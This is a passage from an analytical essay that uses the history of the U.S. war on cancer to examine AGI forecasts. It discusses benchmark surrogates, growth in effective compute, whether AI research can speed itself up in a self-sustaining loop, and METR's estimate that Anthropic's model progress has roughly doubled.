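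*State of play of AI progress* explains that companies concentrate on a benchmark once they see that current techniques can improve its score. The score then rises faster than general ability, much as a drug can shrink tumors without making patients live longer.

OpenAI's records suggest the gap can be large. Naam reports that on real research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the tasks they could complete 80 percent of the time were only about 15 minutes long. According to a rule of thumb from Epoch, the research group behind the ECI, five more points on the index roughly double METR's time horizon. By that rule, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should manage tasks of about four hours and its GPT-6 Astra tasks of about 11 hours. Naam concedes that the two sets of tasks differ,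 which makes the comparison loose, but the sixteenfold gap between 15 minutes and four hours is too large to ignore.

Doctors can validate a surrogate endpoint by checking whether it predicts survival, but nobody can check whether a benchmark predicts AGI, because AGI does not exist. The best available check is whether models with higher scores do more useful work.

Five-year cancer survival can double without saving anyone, but advances in AI are often useful in themselves. A model that writes working code is valuable whether or not AGI is near. The main uncertainty is how far these gains will spread. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Progress on narrow capabilities could speed up without a similar speedup in broad ones, especially if AI improves fastest where computers can check the answers.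 *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) similarly questions the common assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after companies automate AI research, and observes that the industry has narrowed its aim to coding and AI research.

### What rising inputs have brought so far

Cotra's forecast put AGI around the 2050s. She expected *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that is a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one. Most of the error came from algorithms, whose efficiency improved by about 200 percent a year rather than the 30 percent she had assumed from a study of image recognition.

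AI capability rose with effective compute, which supports measuring progress by effort instead of years. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI on AI research to Cotra's model and got a central date of 2043. In 2025 John Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with measured ones and got 2030.

The cancer advocates got nearly as much money from Congress as they had requested, but they misjudged how much work a cure required. Cotra misjudged how fast effort would grow, and her estimate of the work required has not been tested yet. The corrected date of 2030 still depends on that estimate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds it plausible partly because it matches how far AI still seems to have to go. That is an intuitive judgment, as was Sidney Farber's belief in 1969 that a cure for cancer was very close.

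*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each further unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. They think new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. Cancer research showed a similar pattern after the mid-1980s, when the years of life saved per clinical trial began to fall.

### Whether more research labor speeds up AI

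AI could soon add more research labor than any government has ever paid for. A few thousand people now develop the most advanced models. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, according to a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and others, described in InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

Few fields have received a huge influx of researchers while their other inputs stayed constant, and nobody seems to have measured carefully how much faster such a field advanced. The war on cancer is not such a case, because its money paid for staff, animals, equipment and trials all at once. If λ, the exponent relating research speed to effort, were 0.4, as the study of NIH grants and patents roughly suggests, a thousandfold increase in effort would make research about 16 times as fast. But that study covered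 small windfalls, so extrapolating from it to a thousandfold increase is little better than guessing.

Cunningham and colleagues approach the problem through a feedback loop. A cancer drug rarely helps anyone discover the next one, but a better AI model can help researchers find better algorithms, which then produce a better model. They ask when this loop would keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. Their condition is

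return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

Each term measures the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The first term, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, it equals 1. Even this term is uncertain, because estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole training process.

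Using the data available in September 2026, they calculated that a one-point rise in the ECI would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Their rough estimate of the actual gain was 9 percent. In their model, each new point requires 15 percent more research effort to keep algorithms improving at the same pace. After ten points, the company needs about 4 times the original effort. AI supplies 2.4 times, so the company must increase its other inputs about 1.7-fold.

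By that calculation the loop was not self-sustaining, though it seemed to be getting stronger. Naam was more skeptical the same month, estimating that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The 9 and 15 percent figures imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong, so the two estimates disagree widely, and both rest on thin data.

Even if AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to take off, progress could later stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes of equal cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45 percent, and making it a hundred times cheaper still cuts the total by less than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt." Work that AI can't do would limit progress much as clinical trials limit the gains from faster drug design.

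Experiments may limit AI research if researchers can think of ideas faster than their computers can test them. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure how well labor can replace computing power in AI research was inconclusive.

### Inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

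The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the limits METR stated for its estimate. Other ways of analyzing the scores gave speedup factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that the public models alone could show one sudden jump with no lasting change of pace. The case for acceleration therefore depends on unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

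Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it would have given competitors a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much." METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress. This is the finding that bears most directly on serial steps, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

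Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

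That threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic already has. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Her reading is reasonable, but METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the threshold refers to overall capabilities.

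Even a real doubling would not prove that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic was still adding computing power. But it would weaken Naam's argument that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, which he made before METR's report came out.

Other figures from inside the company show that more work translates only loosely into faster progress. InfoCom reports that in August Anthropic's systems did 26 percent of its AI research and development with only general human direction, up from 1 percent in March. If that 26 percent took no time and the rest went no faster, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If METR's estimate is right, AI must also be helping with work that people lead. Naam notes that AI led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the tasks but completed none entirely on its own.

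Employees who used the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. If that were accurate and progress had only doubled, λ would be about 0.3. With the sixfold gain that staff had reported a few months earlier, it would be about 0.4. These values are close to the one from the patent study, but that may be a coincidence. The productivity figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people tend to overrate such gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." If the true gains were smaller than staff reported, λ would be higher.

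### What to change in an AGI forecast

The cancer case should make AGI forecasters less confident about W, the work required. The advocates of 1971 underestimated it at least fivefold, and about fifteenfold if the later money was as productive as the original budget. Like AI forecasters, they had seen dramatic early results and had leading experts on their side. AI forecasters have much better data than they did on how capability responds to effort, but still can't measure how far away the goal is any better.

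The delay to AGI from such a mistake would depend on whether effort keeps growing. The invented figures below show how long the wait would be if W is 10, 100 or 1,000 years of work at today's level of effort.

| Years until the goal | W = 10 | W = 100 | W = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort stays at today's level | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Effort doubles every year, λ = 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Effort doubles every year, λ = 0.4 | 5 | 13 | 21 |
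| Effort doubles for five years, then stays level, λ = 1 | 3 | 9 | 66 |

As long as effort doubles every year at full returns, underestimating the work tenfold adds a delay of only three or four years. The same mistake delayed the cancer program far more because its budget soon leveled off. AI companies could face the same problem if they run short of electricity or investors, or if governments slow them down. An early date for AGI therefore depends less on estimating W correctly than on continued growth, and a forecaster should give some weight to the last row.

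Forecasters should also allow time for serial steps, which must happen one after another and so set a minimum wait however fast effort grows. These steps are probably much shorter in AI than in cancer research, though nobody knows how many new ideas AGI needs. Extrapolating the past year's acceleration allows no time for serial steps. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away, but acknowledges that bottlenecks could appear.

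The cancer case gives no reason to go back to forecasting AI by counting calendar years. The NCI's extra money probably brought treatments sooner, and AI capability has tracked computing power more closely than cancer deaths tracked research spending. The NCI's history can't help predict how fast AI companies will add chips. Software also shouldn't face the long waits of clinical trials, unless the forecast is about something AI would have to prove in patients, such as a cure for cancer.
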